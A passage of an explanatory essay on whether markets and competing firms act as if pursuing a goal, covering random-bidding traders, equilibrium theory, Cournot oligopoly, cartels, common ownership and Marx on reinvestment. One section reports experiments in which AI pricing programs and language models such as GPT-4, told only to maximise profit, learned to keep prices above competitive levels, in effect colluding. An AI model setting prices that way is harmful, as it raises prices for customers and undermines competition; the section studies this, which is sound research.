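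Hayek (1968) proposed keeping the word "economy" for orders that serve specified ends, because the word suggests a single plan. He called the market order a catallaxy, from a Greek verb for exchanging that could also mean accepting a newcomer into the community or making a friend of an enemy. Two people can trade without agreeing about anything except the trade, and they are more likely to gain from it the more their needs differ. Hayek accepted that people who trade this way also help others pursue aims they would object to, as a baker does when he sells bread to everyone.

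Hayek also acknowledged that a catallaxy doesn't ensure that more important needs are met before less important ones, since it contains no ranking by which to compare them. It only tends towards a state in which meeting one need takes no more from the others than it has to. A rich man's poodle may get its haircut before a poor man gets his medicine, even if the haircut wastes no resources.

If Hayek is right, a market does not have a goal in the way a driver does. But an observer can measure how well a market avoids waste, and the market might act as if it were trying to.

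### Traders who bid at random

Economists measure a market's allocative efficiency by dividing the gains people make from trade by the largest gains they could have made. Suppose one buyer would pay up to €5 for a loaf and another up to €2, while one baker can make a loaf for €1 and another for €4. The largest possible gain is €4, from a single sale between the €5 buyer and the €1 baker. If the €5 buyer instead buys from the €4 baker, and the €2 buyer from the €1 baker, each sale creates a gain of €1. The total gain is then €2, so allocative efficiency is 50%, even though there are twice as many sales. An economy that maximised the number of transactions, as Owocki and Schmachtenberger say ours does, would produce the second outcome.

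In experiments that Edward Chamberlin published in 1948, buyers and sellers met at random and haggled in pairs. Gjerstad and Shachat recount in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* that prices fluctuated and the traders missed much of the possible gain. In 1962, Vernon Smith instead used a continuous double auction, in which buyers can publicly announce bids and sellers can publicly announce offers at any time. He told each trader privately what a unit was worth to them or would cost them, and nobody knew the overall supply or demand. Even so, prices quickly approached the equilibrium price, at which people want to buy exactly as many units as others want to sell, and the traders obtained nearly all the possible gains.

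Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder accidentally found evidence against crediting Smith's results to his traders' efforts to make money. After the stock market crash of 1987, which many people blamed on computerised trading, Sunder taught a course in which students wrote programs to trade against each other. The students challenged him to enter one of his own. Sunder (2022), in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, recalls that the program he and Gode wrote had a single line of code. A seller asked for a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer bid a random price between zero and the unit's value to it. The program had no memory and no strategy for increasing its profit.

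Twelve copies of this program, six buying and six selling, traded at prices that fluctuated before settling near the $82 to $86 that theory predicted. Their efficiency was about 99%, practically the same as the students'. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for an error in their software. They found many bugs, but none explained the result.

A 1993 study, described in Ladley's (2012) *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, compared three kinds of trader in markets with five different patterns of supply and demand. The human traders were graduate business students. One group of programs chose prices at random from 1 to 200, even if that meant a loss. The other group also chose at random but could not propose a price at which they would lose money. Markets with this no-loss rule came close to 99% efficiency, as did the human markets. Markets of unrestricted programs reached no more than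 about 90%, and their prices never settled.

In the four-person bread market, random bids make the best outcome the most likely one without anyone aiming at it. The keener buyer bids anything up to €5 and the other anything up to €2, so the keener buyer bids higher four times out of five. The second buyer can never trade with the expensive baker, because no price suits them both.

Critics have since narrowed Gode and Sunder's conclusion. *Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) showed that when supply and demand are not symmetrical, the random traders' average price can be well away from equilibrium, by a predictable amount. Cliff and Bruten built slightly more sophisticated programs that adjusted their bids through simple learning, and these behaved much more like people.

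Gjerstad and Shachat doubt that prices converge even in the original set-up. In a typical trading period, prices varied more with random traders (a standard deviation of 8.53) than with human ones (1.70). They ask whether anyone would say the price of wheat had settled if the first contract of the morning sold for $624, the next for $371 and a later one for $736, and the same thing happened the next day.

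They also object to calling the no-loss rule a budget that the market imposes. A real exchange may stop a buyer from bidding money she doesn't have, but it can't stop her from paying more than the goods are worth to her, because it has no information about that value. The rule is therefore a small amount of good sense on each trader's part. We can still conclude that, surprisingly, very little good sense is enough, but "no intelligence at all" is an overstatement.

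The rest of the market's efficiency comes from the auction's rules. Gode and Sunder's software cancelled all outstanding bids and offers after every sale, so unsuccessful traders kept getting new chances. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2008), in *Allocative efficiency and traders' protection under zero intelligence behavior*, simulated markets of 200 random traders with and without this rule. Average efficiency was 91% with it and just under 50% when old bids stayed in place and each trader had only one chance.

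A market's efficiency depends on its trading rules. Traders who bid at random achieve 99% in a double auction, but Chamberlin's haggling and the one-chance auction both did much worse. Hitting an easy target, like the enlarged one in MacDermott and colleagues' grid, is poor evidence of aiming, but these comparisons show that efficiency is not an easy target for a market. A double auction is organised in a way that produces gains from trade, and the people who wrote its rules organised it that way.

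### A formula that a market maximises

Laboratory auctions usually involve one good. The best-known result for a whole economy is the first welfare theorem. Under this theorem, a competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning nobody could be made better off without making somebody else worse off. The theorem assumes that no one is big enough to influence prices, that people always want more of something, and that everything they care about has a price.

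Efficiency in this sense is a weak requirement. If two people both want as much bread as they can get and there are 100 loaves, giving all 100 to one of them is efficient, and so is giving each 50. Any division is efficient as long as no loaf is wasted. An objective function has to give each outcome a number, but the theorem only sorts outcomes into efficient and inefficient ones.

Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale found a proper objective function in 1959 while they were studying bets on horse races, in *Consensus of Subjective Probabilities*. In its general form, their result applies when buyers with fixed budgets compete for a fixed stock of goods, and when a buyer who gets twice as much of everything is exactly twice as well off. In such a market, the equilibrium is the division of goods that makes this sum as large as possible:

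B₁ × log(u₁) + B₂ × log(u₂) + … , with one term for every buyer

Here B is a buyer's budget and u is her utility, a measure of how well off the goods make her. Because of the logarithm, the formula counts percentage gains in utility. A 1% gain for a buyer with €90 adds nine times as much to the sum as the same gain for a buyer with €10.

Take the 100 loaves again, and let utility be the number of loaves a buyer gets. If one buyer has €90 and the other has €10, the price settles at €1 and they get 90 loaves and 10. With €50 each, they get 50 and 50. The formula picks out the same divisions:

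| Division of the loaves | Sum with budgets of €90 and €10 | Sum with budgets of €50 each |
|---|---|---|
| 95 and 5 | 425.9 | 308.2 |
| 90 and 10 | **428.0** | 340.1 |
| 80 and 20 | 424.3 | 368.9 |
| 50 and 50 | 391.2 | **391.2** |

This is unsurprising with a single good, since both buyers simply spend all they have on it. Suppose there are also 100 bottles of milk. One buyer likes a loaf twice as much as a bottle, and the other likes a bottle twice as much as a loaf. If each has €50, the bread lover buys all the bread, the milk lover buys all the milk, and both goods cost 50 cents. If the bread lover has €90 and the milk lover €10, a loaf costs about 67 cents and a bottle about 33. The bread lover then buys all the bread and 70 bottles of milk, leaving 30 for the milk lover. The formula predicts all these numbers, even if neither buyer knows it.

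Ordinary price changes can lead such a market to its maximum. If loaves cost 80 cents in the one-good example, buyers want 125, and the shortage pushes the price up. Yun Kuen Cheung, Richard Cole and Nikhil Devanur showed in 2013 that, in a broad class of these markets, raising the price of scarce goods and lowering the price of unsold ones amounts to gradient descent. Gradient descent is a standard way of finding the lowest point of a curve by repeatedly stepping downhill. Here the curve is a mirror image of Eisenberg and Gale's formula, and its lowest point is at the equilibrium prices.

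This is the strongest case for saying that a market has an as-if goal. An observer who knows the budgets and tastes can predict both the prices and who gets what. If half the milk goes sour, she can predict the new outcome by putting the smaller stock into the same formula. This market weights people's wants by their money, much as a betting market weights traders' beliefs by their wealth.

But the formula changes whenever the distribution of money does. If the bread lover loses his wallet, the market moves toward a different outcome rather than finding a new route to the old one. Hayek himself pointed out that praising a market for satisfying demand is circular, because how strongly people can demand different goods depends on their incomes, which themselves depend on the market. He proposed judging markets by whether their rules improve the prospects of a person picked at random, rather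 than by how far they satisfy any given set of ends. Improving those prospects may be a good goal for a legislator, but prices don't pursue it.

Takashi Negishi proved more generally in 1960 that, under standard assumptions, any competitive equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities. The weights depend on how much an extra euro is worth to each person in that equilibrium. In general, we can't calculate them until we know the outcome, so we can't use the weighted sum to predict that outcome. Eisenberg and Gale's formula is more useful because its weights are the budgets, which an observer can know in advance.

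### When no single formula fits

Economists often simplify by treating all the consumers in a country as a single consumer. If that always worked, the economy would have something very like preferences. It doesn't always work, because people's combined choices can be inconsistent even when each person's choices are consistent.

Suppose Clara and David each have €10 to spend on bread and rice. Clara's priority is plenty of bread, and she buys rice only if bread is cheap enough to leave her some money. David's priority is plenty of rice, and he buys bread only if he has money left.

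| | Bread €2, rice €1 | Bread €1, rice €2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clara buys | 5 loaves | 4 loaves, 3 bags of rice |
| David buys | 3 loaves, 4 bags of rice | 5 bags of rice |
| Together | 8 loaves, 4 bags of rice | 4 loaves, 8 bags of rice |

Clara and David each behave sensibly. But if one shopper with €20 had made their combined purchases, her choices would be inconsistent. At the first prices, she chose 8 loaves and 4 bags, although 4 loaves and 8 bags would have cost her only €16. At the second prices, she did the reverse, again turning down a basket that would have cost €16. She can't prefer each basket to the other, so no consistent set of preferences explains their combined purchases.

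Between 1972 and 1974, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that the consistency of individual consumers guarantees almost nothing about how their total demand behaves. Suppose a rule links prices to total demand without sudden jumps, depends only on relative prices, and keeps the value of what people want to buy equal to the value of what they have to sell. For any such rule, some group of perfectly consistent consumers would produce exactly that pattern of demand, provided that no price is too close to zero.

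The theorem shows what is possible, and actual consumers' total demand may be more regular. Gary Becker showed in 1962 that some regularity doesn't depend on consistent preferences. If people choose at random from what they can afford, they still buy less of a good on average when its price rises, because fewer of the baskets they can afford contain much of it. So an economist can often predict that a sugar tax will reduce sugar sales, but saying that the economy has preferences about sugar is a much stronger claim.

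Alan Kirman criticised that step in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (1992). He argued that even if total demand looks like one person's choices, that imaginary person may react to a new policy differently from the real people combined. The imaginary person may also prefer one situation to another when every real person prefers the second. In that case, the as-if goal might predict what people buy at given prices but would be no guide to what anybody wants.

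Prices also don't always reach an equilibrium, as Herbert Scarf showed with a simple example in 1960. One person owns a crate of bread and wants equal amounts of bread and cheese. A second owns a crate of cheese and wants equal amounts of cheese and wine. A third owns a crate of wine and wants equal amounts of wine and bread. Supply matches demand only when all three prices are equal. An imaginary auctioneer announces prices, raises those of goods in short supply, lowers those of goods in surplus, and allows no trade until everything balances.

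Suppose the auctioneer starts with bread at €2 a crate and cheese and wine at €1. The owner of the bread wants two-thirds of a crate each of bread and cheese. The owner of the cheese wants half a crate each of cheese and wine, and the owner of the wine can afford only a third of a crate each of wine and bread. In total, people want exactly one crate of bread, more than one of cheese and less than one of wine. The auctioneer therefore raises the price of cheese and leaves the price of bread alone for the moment, although bread is the good that costs too much. The imbalance keeps moving from one good to the next.

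As prices change in this way, the product of the three prices and the sum of their squares stay constant. For a given sum of squares, the product is largest when the prices are equal. If the prices start out unequal, their product stays below that maximum, so they circle the equilibrium forever.

Real markets have no such auctioneer. In 2004, Christopher Anderson, Charles Plott and colleagues recreated Scarf's economy in a laboratory double auction to test whether real traders would do better. Average prices circled the equilibrium in the direction that Scarf's theory predicted, and when the experimenters changed the set-up to one that should be stable, prices converged. So people following their own interests under good trading rules don't always find the efficient outcome, even when it exists and is unique. We don't know how common such cycles are outside the laboratory, but the existence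 of an equilibrium doesn't show that an economy behaves as if it were seeking it.

### Harms without a price

A more familiar failure occurs when something people care about has no price. Suppose a bakery saves €10 a day by heating its ovens with coal instead of gas, and the soot does €30 of damage a day to the washing at a laundry next door. If the bakery can pollute the air for free, it will burn coal, and the two businesses together will be €20 a day worse off than if it had used gas. This can happen even when supply equals demand in the markets for bread, coal and laundry.

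If the laundry is the only victim, it could pay the bakery €15 a day to switch to gas, and both would gain. If the same damage is spread over 10,000 households, each loses only 0.3 cents a day and none has much reason to organise the payment. LiCalzi and colleagues cite a 1975 proof that even random traders who never accept a loss will reach an efficient outcome if they can keep trading for long enough. The proof also excludes harms to people outside the trade.

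Climate change is the largest harm of this kind, and Owocki and Schmachtenberger used it as their main evidence that the economy is pursuing a goal opposed to ours. The soot example suggests that the damage is instead a by-product that prices leave out, like the harm refrigerants did to the ozone layer. If the town taxes the bakery €30 a day for its soot, the bakery will switch to gas.

Which things have a price depends largely on law and politics. *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (Danzig, 2022) compares these systems because each reduces a complicated world to a narrow set of inputs, which in a market are prices. Danzig observes that people often introduced such systems as neutral ways of allocating things, and that others noticed and challenged the values built into them only when the systems failed. If a legislature starts charging for soot, it changes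 what a market behaves as if it were maximising. A change in the distribution of wealth does the same.

### Where profit and growth come in

Where prices do maximise something, it is not profit. When the baker who can make a loaf for €1 sells it to the buyer who values it at €5, the gain is €4 whether the price is €1.50 or €4.50. The price decides how much of the gain the baker keeps as profit, and it has no effect on the total. In Eisenberg and Gale's market, the sellers take in €100 however people's tastes change, because the buyers always spend their whole budgets. Firms may all be pursuing profit, and their efforts may help to bring about an efficient outcome, but total profit is still not the quantity that the outcome maximises. (Firms with power over prices are a different matter, since the welfare theorem no longer applies to them.)

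The price system doesn't maximise accumulation either. The welfare theorem also covers choices between the present and the future, as long as people can trade in both. For example, a village must decide how much of its grain to eat and how much to sow. If the villagers are patient, prices will lead them to sow a lot and the village will grow richer, but if they would rather eat well now, they will sow little and it will get poorer. Both outcomes can be efficient, because efficiency depends on the villagers' own preferences, including how patient they are.

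Yet many observers see a tendency in markets that these formulas leave out. Farrell (2023), in *Shoggoths amongst us*, quotes the statistician Cosma Shalizi's description of the market system as a vast information processor with no human-like purpose but "an implacable drive" to expand. Farrell denies that markets can choose on their own behalf, but he thinks they have collective tendencies that can't easily be reduced to anyone's desires. If expansion is one of those tendencies, prices alone don't explain it, because they would work just as well in a shrinking village as in a growing one.

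## Whether competing firms maximise their total profit

A market in which no firm can influence prices doesn't maximise profit. But most real firms have some influence over their prices, so perhaps the few large firms in an industry together make as much profit as they can. Quiet Babylon's blog post assumed something like this when it treated all profit-seeking firms as one AI. We can test the idea with a model that the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838.

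### From one mill to many

Suppose the mills on an island all sell the same flour. Each mill decides how many sacks to produce a day, and the price in euros then settles at 100 minus the total number of sacks. A sack costs €10 to produce. If there is only one mill and it produces Q sacks, its daily profit is:

(100 − Q − 10) × Q = (90 − Q) × Q

This is largest when Q is 45. The price is then €55 and the mill earns €2,025.

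If a second mill opens, each has to take the other's output into account. When one produces x sacks, the other earns most by producing half of 90 − x. Both mills are doing this only when each produces 30 sacks. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. The price is €40 and each mill earns €900, so together they earn €1,800, which is less than the single mill made. A general formula in *Autocratic strategies in Cournot oligopoly game* (2025) implies that each of N mills will produce 90 / (N + 1) sacks:

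| Number of mills | Sacks per mill | Price | Total profit | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | €55 | €2,025 | €3,037.50 |
| 2 | 30 | €40 | €1,800 | €3,600 |
| 9 | 9 | €19 | €729 | €4,009.50 |
| 99 | 0.9 | €10.90 | €80 | €4,049.60 |

Total surplus is the mills' profit plus the buyers' gains, which are the difference between what the flour is worth to the buyers and what they pay. As the number of mills grows, total surplus approaches its maximum of €4,050 and total profit approaches zero.

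The mills earn less in total because each pursues its own profit. Suppose two mills agree to produce 22.5 sacks each and so earn €1,012.50 each, half of what one mill would earn without a competitor. If one of them secretly produces an extra sack, the price falls from €55 to €54. The cheat earns €21.50 more and its rival earns €22.50 less. A miller who cares only about her own profit will produce the extra sack, even though it reduces the mills' combined profit by €1.

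Profit also attracts new mills. If it costs €100 a day to keep a mill open, an eighth mill can just cover its costs, and all eight together then make no profit. Total surplus, after subtracting the cost of keeping the mills open, would be highest with three mills.

Total profit can fall even faster if two mills announce prices instead of choosing outputs. If buyers always go to the cheaper mill, each mill gains by undercutting the other until the price of flour falls to €10 and neither makes any profit.

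### What the mills maximise instead

The flour market nevertheless has an as-if goal. In *Potential Games* (1996), the game theorists Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley studied situations in which one formula captures everybody's incentives. They called it a potential. Whenever one participant changes course and the others don't, the potential changes by exactly as much as that participant's own payoff. For the flour market, the potential is:

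total surplus − ½ × (the sum of the squares of the mills' outputs)

The extra sack that broke the agreement shows how this works. It raised total surplus by €44.50 and half the sum of squares by 23. The potential therefore rose by 21.50, exactly what the cheating mill gained. Since every change that benefits the mill making it also raises the potential, mills that take turns improving their own results climb towards its maximum, which is the Nash equilibrium. With two mills, the figures are:

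| Sacks per mill | Total profit | Total surplus | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5 | **2,025** | 3,037.50 | 2,531.25 |
| 30 | 1,800 | 3,600 | **2,700** |
| 45 | 0 | **4,050** | 2,025 |

An observer can predict what the mills will do by finding the output that maximises the potential, not profit or surplus. If the cost of a sack rises to €13, she can put the new cost into the formula and correctly predict that each mill will cut its output to 29. But no miller has any reason to care about the sum of squared outputs, and probably none has ever calculated it.

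With a single mill, the potential is that mill's profit. With many small mills, the squares hardly matter, and the potential is almost the same as total surplus. The economist Margaret Slade wrote in *What Does an Oligopoly Maximize?* (1994) that a monopolist maximises profit and a competitive industry behaves as if it were maximising social welfare. She worked out when an oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers, behaves as if it were maximising a "fictitious" objective. She also showed that equilibria which don't maximise this objective are generally unstable, so firms are unlikely to stay at them. *What does a dynamic oligopoly maximize?* (2024) extends the approach to firms that extract a resource over time, by constructing an imaginary monopoly that would make the same choices.

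The result depends on the shape of demand. Yildiz's lecture slides *Potential Games* (2024) note that Cournot's model has an exact potential only if the price falls in a straight line as output rises. *Network Cournot Competition* (2014) shows that, when the price does fall this way, a weaker kind of potential exists whatever the firms' costs, even if they compete in several connected markets.

The as-if goal isn't unique either. The product of the two mills' outputs and the profit on each sack is also largest when both mills produce 30. Monderer and Shapley discuss this formula too. With three or more firms, according to *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016), Cournot's model is strategically equivalent both to a game in which all the players want the same thing and to one in which their gains and losses always cancel out. This is possible because a mill's choice depends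 only on how its own output affects its profit. A bonus that depended only on the other mills' output wouldn't change how many sacks any miller produced. We therefore can't tell from the outputs alone whether the millers' goals are shared or opposed.

### When rivals pursue their joint profit

A group of firms will move towards its highest total profit if each firm has a reason to care about what its rivals lose. The most direct way to arrange this is a cartel, an agreement among competitors to restrict output or raise prices. *A Gibbsian approach to potential game theory* shows for Cournot's model that if the mills stick to such an agreement, the potential is their total profit. The agreement therefore changes the mills' as-if goal, even though the mills and their customers are the same.

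Firms usually can't enforce a cartel in court, so they need another way to discourage cheating. In 1971 the economist James Friedman showed that the prospect of future dealings can be enough. Suppose each mill produces 22.5 sacks for as long as the other does, but goes back to 30 for good if the other cheats. A mill that cheats can make €1,139 in one day by producing 33.75 sacks, but from then on it earns €900 a day instead of €1,012.50. Cheating pays only if the miller values a euro tomorrow at less than about 53 cents today. With nine mills, the threshold is 74 cents, because a mill has more to gain by cheating.

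Hardly anyone is that impatient from one day to the next, so collusion looks easy in this calculation. It is harder in practice because a mill may need months to discover that its rival is cheating. The mills also have to settle on one of many possible arrangements, since producing 30 sacks each every day is also an equilibrium of the repeated game.

In *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reported that many cartels collapse within a year, while others last for decades. Cheating destroyed some cartels, but the greatest difficulties were new competitors and the need to renegotiate when conditions changed.

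Rivals may also compete less if they have the same owners. An investor with equal stakes in both mills would want each to produce 22.5 sacks. Economists describe how far a manager goes along with this by a profit weight, the value she gives a euro of the rival's profit relative to a euro of her own. At a weight of 0, the two mills earn €1,800 together, and at a weight of 1 they earn €2,025. At a weight of one half, they produce about 25.7 sacks each and earn €1,984 together, which recovers most of the profit they would lose by competing fully.

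José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu looked for this effect among American airlines in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018). A few large investment companies hold shares in several competing airlines. The economists compared ticket prices on the same routes over time and found that prices rose when the airlines flying a route came to have more owners in common. They estimated that fares were 3% to 7% higher than they would have been under separate ownership. Part of their evidence came from BlackRock's purchase of another large investment manager in 2009, which changed who owned the airlines for reasons largely unrelated to any particular route.

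Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone disputed this in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022). The original measure of common ownership combines the investors' holdings with each airline's share of the passengers on a route. Dennis and his co-authors found that the link with prices came from the passenger shares, not the holdings. That is a serious problem because an airline's share of a route can change along with its fares for many reasons unrelated to its owners.

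It is also unclear how an investment company with 5% of an airline's shares would persuade the people who set fares to compete less with a rival. One suggestion is that it doesn't have to. If common owners let executives' pay depend less on their own company's results, those executives have less reason to start a price war.

### Pricing programs that nobody told to collude

Many companies now let software set their prices. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) reports that economists have worried since about 2015 about algorithmic collusion, in which independent pricing programs learn to keep prices above the competitive level.

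The best-known demonstration is *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by Emilio Calvano and three colleagues. They had two programs compete using Q-learning, a method that estimates the profit from each price and updates the estimates by trial and error. The programs couldn't communicate and weren't instructed to cooperate. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, they typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopolist would have made. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and over the next few rounds both returned to roughly their earlier prices.

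The high price survived a disturbance, which is some of the best evidence that rivals can literally pursue joint profit. But few real companies could run so many rounds of practice, and a cleverer competitor could exploit such programs. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, therefore tested language models, which need no special training, in the same kind of market.

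In the main experiment, two copies of GPT-4 each set a price for 300 rounds. Each saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profit, and wrote notes for its next round. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they didn't mention cooperation or reveal that the competitor was a machine. There were 21 runs with each of two sets of instructions. One set repeated that profit came first, and the other added that undercutting a competitor usually brings more sales.

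Both sets of instructions led to prices above the Nash equilibrium, which is about 1.47 in this market. A monopolist controlling both firms would charge about 1.92. With the instructions that mentioned undercutting, the average price was 1.69. With the other set, prices were usually higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the maximum. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues gave the instructions that put profit first to a newer model, GPT-5.2, and the average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the equilibrium price to the monopoly price.

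They also looked for the cause in the models' notes. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, they returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced the model's plan with a warning against price wars, and let it choose again. Prices rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Inserting a plan to undercut lowered them by about the same amount.

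But fear of price wars explains only part of the high prices. The 239 sentences came from more than 88,000. The models' retaliation was also mild. When one cut its price by 10 cents, the other's next price was lower by about 1 cent under the first set of instructions and by a fifth of a cent under the second. When the researchers told the models to prefer earlier profit to later profit, which should make a calculating firm more willing to undercut its rival, the average price hardly changed.

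Even here, when the two firms had different instructions, the one whose instructions mentioned undercutting charged less and earned more, although it did less for their joint profit.

In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) had language models choose how much to produce, as the island's mills do, and how much to invest in cutting costs. In nine runs with two copies of GPT-4, average prices were between 10% and more than 80% above the equilibrium price. In three runs with five firms of different sizes, they were 12% to 32% above it. The four larger firms held back their output, while the smallest, with 5% of the market, produced more than its equilibrium amount and at times made over twice its equilibrium profit.

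The high prices depended on who else was in the market. When GPT-4 faced a program that always chose the most profitable response to the previous round, prices stayed at the competitive level. When such programs ran the two largest of the five firms, the price fell almost to equilibrium. Deshpande and Jacobson conclude that the models were colluding deliberately, since the models had found the best strategy against other opponents. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a rival that keeps changing its behaviour is harder to learn about than one that follows a fixed rule. Deshpande and Jacobson also ran few trials, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

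Others doubt that high prices are a sign of strategy. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, report two studies which suggest that trial-and-error programs set high prices because they stop exploring before they discover that a lower price would earn more. Forcing them to explore more moved prices towards the competitive level. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) finds that a flawed estimate of demand can also be enough to produce high prices. Suppose two bakers happen to raise their prices in the same week. Each loses few customers, because the other shop has become expensive too. If each ignores the other's price and concludes that her own customers are very loyal, she will raise her price again. Both make more money, but the high price is an emergent regularity because neither is trying to protect it.

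Each explanation may hold in some markets. Outside the laboratory, Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. In places with two or three competing stations, profit margins rose only where all of them had adopted it. The researchers had no list of adopters, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in a station's pricing. If they inferred correctly, the software raised the stations' joint profit, but we can't tell from the margins whether it did so through threats or mistakes.

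### High markups without a common goal

If firms across whole economies were moving towards maximising their total profit, we would expect markups to rise. A markup is the amount by which a price exceeds marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. In *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (2020), Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated that the average markup of listed American companies rose from 21% in 1980 to 61% in 2016. Most of the increase came from companies whose markups were already high, and the typical company's markup hardly changed.

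Company accounts don't show marginal cost, so the three economists inferred it from the ratio of sales to the direct costs of production, adjusted for how much output rises with those inputs. James Traina objected that companies now spend relatively more on marketing and management. When he counted this spending as a cost of production, most of the estimated increase in markups disappeared. Steve Bond and colleagues raised a more fundamental problem in *Some Unpleasant Markup Arithmetic* (2021). The method requires data on physical output, but researchers usually have only revenue, which also depends on prices. They argued that estimates based on revenue alone may contain no information about markups.

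Hendrik Döpper and colleagues also found rising markups, using data on prices and quantities rather than company accounts. They estimated that markups on more than 100 kinds of consumer products in American shops rose by about 30% between 2006 and 2019, mainly because costs fell while prices did not. Shoppers had also become less sensitive to price. Fish and colleagues cite research showing that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, but this may be because firms with growing markups have more money to spend on AI.

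Even a large, well-measured increase wouldn't show that rivals were pursuing joint profit. The island's two mills charge €40 for a sack that costs €10, a markup of 300%, while each tries to take sales from the other. To detect joint profit-seeking, we have to estimate what prices would be if each firm cared only about its own profit, then check whether actual prices are higher.

Economists have tested whether competing firms maximise their total profit in a few industries. Aviv Nevo estimated in 2001 that American breakfast cereal makers kept more than 45% of the price after paying their marginal costs, but he could explain this without collusion because each company owned many distinctive brands. Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson later found that the assumption that each cereal maker maximised only its own profit fitted the data better than the assumption that it also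 took account of its shareholders' stakes in rivals.

In 2008 the second and third largest brewers in the United States, Miller and Coors, combined their American operations. Their prices rose soon afterwards, as did those of their main competitor, Anheuser-Busch. Nathan Miller and Matthew Weinberg (2017) found that independent pricing couldn't explain the size of Anheuser-Busch's increase unless its costs had jumped at the same time while importers' costs had not. On their estimates, each of the two big brewers gave the other's profit a weight well above 0 but well below 1 after the merger.

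## How reinvestment drives accumulation

When a brewery's owners put a year's profit back into the business, the next year's profit comes from a larger brewery, and there may be more to reinvest. This loop, unlike prices alone, might explain the drive to expand that many observers see in markets. Karl Marx built his account of capitalism around the loop.

### Buying in order to sell

In *The General Formula for Capital*, Marx compared two ways of using money. A peasant sells corn for £3 and buys clothes with it, which Marx wrote as C–M–C, for commodity, money, commodity. The peasant can stop once he has his clothes. A merchant buys 2,000 pounds of cotton for £100 and sells it for £110, which Marx wrote as M–C–M′, where M′ is larger than M. The merchant would have no reason to trade if he only got his £100 back, so his aim must be the extra £10.

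The merchant has no obvious place to stop, because if it was worth turning £100 into £110, it is worth turning £110 into £121. If he locks the money in a chest or spends it on clothes, it stops growing and is no longer capital in Marx's sense. Marx concluded that the circulation of capital has no limits, whereas the peasant's trading ends when he has what he needs.

A manufacturer follows the same circuit with production in the middle, which *Capital Volume II* writes as M–C…P…C′–M′. The cotton spinner in Marx's *Capital Volume One* starts with £10,000. He spends £8,000 on cotton and machinery and £2,000 on wages, and sells the yarn for £12,000. If he invests the extra £2,000 in the same way, it brings in £400 in the next round, and that £400 then brings in £80. Meanwhile, the original £10,000 goes on bringing in £2,000 a round. His total capital depends on how much of the profit he spends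 on himself:

| Rounds completed | He reinvests everything | He reinvests half | He spends it all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £10,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| 1 | £12,000 | £11,000 | £10,000 |
| 2 | £14,400 | £12,100 | £10,000 |
| 3 | £17,280 | £13,310 | £10,000 |
| 10 | £61,917 | £25,937 | £10,000 |

Marx believed the profit came from the spinner's workers, who added £4,000 to the value of the materials and received £2,000 in wages. Most economists today reject the theory of value behind this claim, but the arithmetic of reinvestment is the same wherever the profit comes from.

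The table leaves out that the spinner can expand only if he can find more cotton, machines and workers. A single mill can usually find these. But for a whole economy to expand, as Marx pointed out, the extra machines and the food for the extra workers must already be part of what the country produced that year.

### The capitalist as capital personified

The spinner chooses how much to reinvest, and Marx calls the choice "his deliberate act". But Marx also holds that an owner acts as a capitalist only insofar as his motive is to increase his money. Marx calls him "capital personified" in that role. A mill owner may love opera and find cotton dull, but she decides whether to buy a new spinning machine based on whether it will pay.

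Marx thought the capitalist shares the miser's desire for unlimited wealth, but that what is a personal oddity in the miser is, in the capitalist, the effect of a "social mechanism, of which he is but one of the wheels". That mechanism is competition. As production develops, running a business takes more and more capital, so an owner has to keep enlarging her capital just to preserve it. If a rival mill installs faster machines and cuts the price of yarn, our opera lover, who has spent all her profits on her private box, can't afford the same machines and may lose her mill as well. Market selection could ruin her even if she never noticed the danger, whereas Marx's capitalist sees it and reinvests to avoid it.

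Competition sets a minimum rate of reinvestment, but Marx's own evidence suggests that this minimum often leaves an owner plenty to spend. He quotes a 1795 history of Manchester, in which the early manufacturers lived so frugally that neighbours gossiped about one who served his guests a pint of foreign wine. By the end of the century the manufacturers lived in luxury, and their trade had grown enormously. Marx explained that an owner's spending can rise along with his accumulation, and that a show of wealth even helps him to borrow. In the table, a spinner who spends half his profit still more than doubles his capital in ten rounds.

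### Is capital a subject?

Marx sometimes went further and wrote as if capital itself were acting. In the merchant's circuit, money turns into cotton and back into money, and what Marx called value persists through these changes and grows. The Hobgoblin's *Marx, capitalism and the 'automatic subject'* quotes a translation in which value "becomes transformed into an automatic subject". In the English edition of 1887, it assumes "an automatically active character" instead. A subject, in the tradition of the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, is something that acts and remains itself as it changes, as a person does while growing up. "Automatic" means it runs without anyone directing it.

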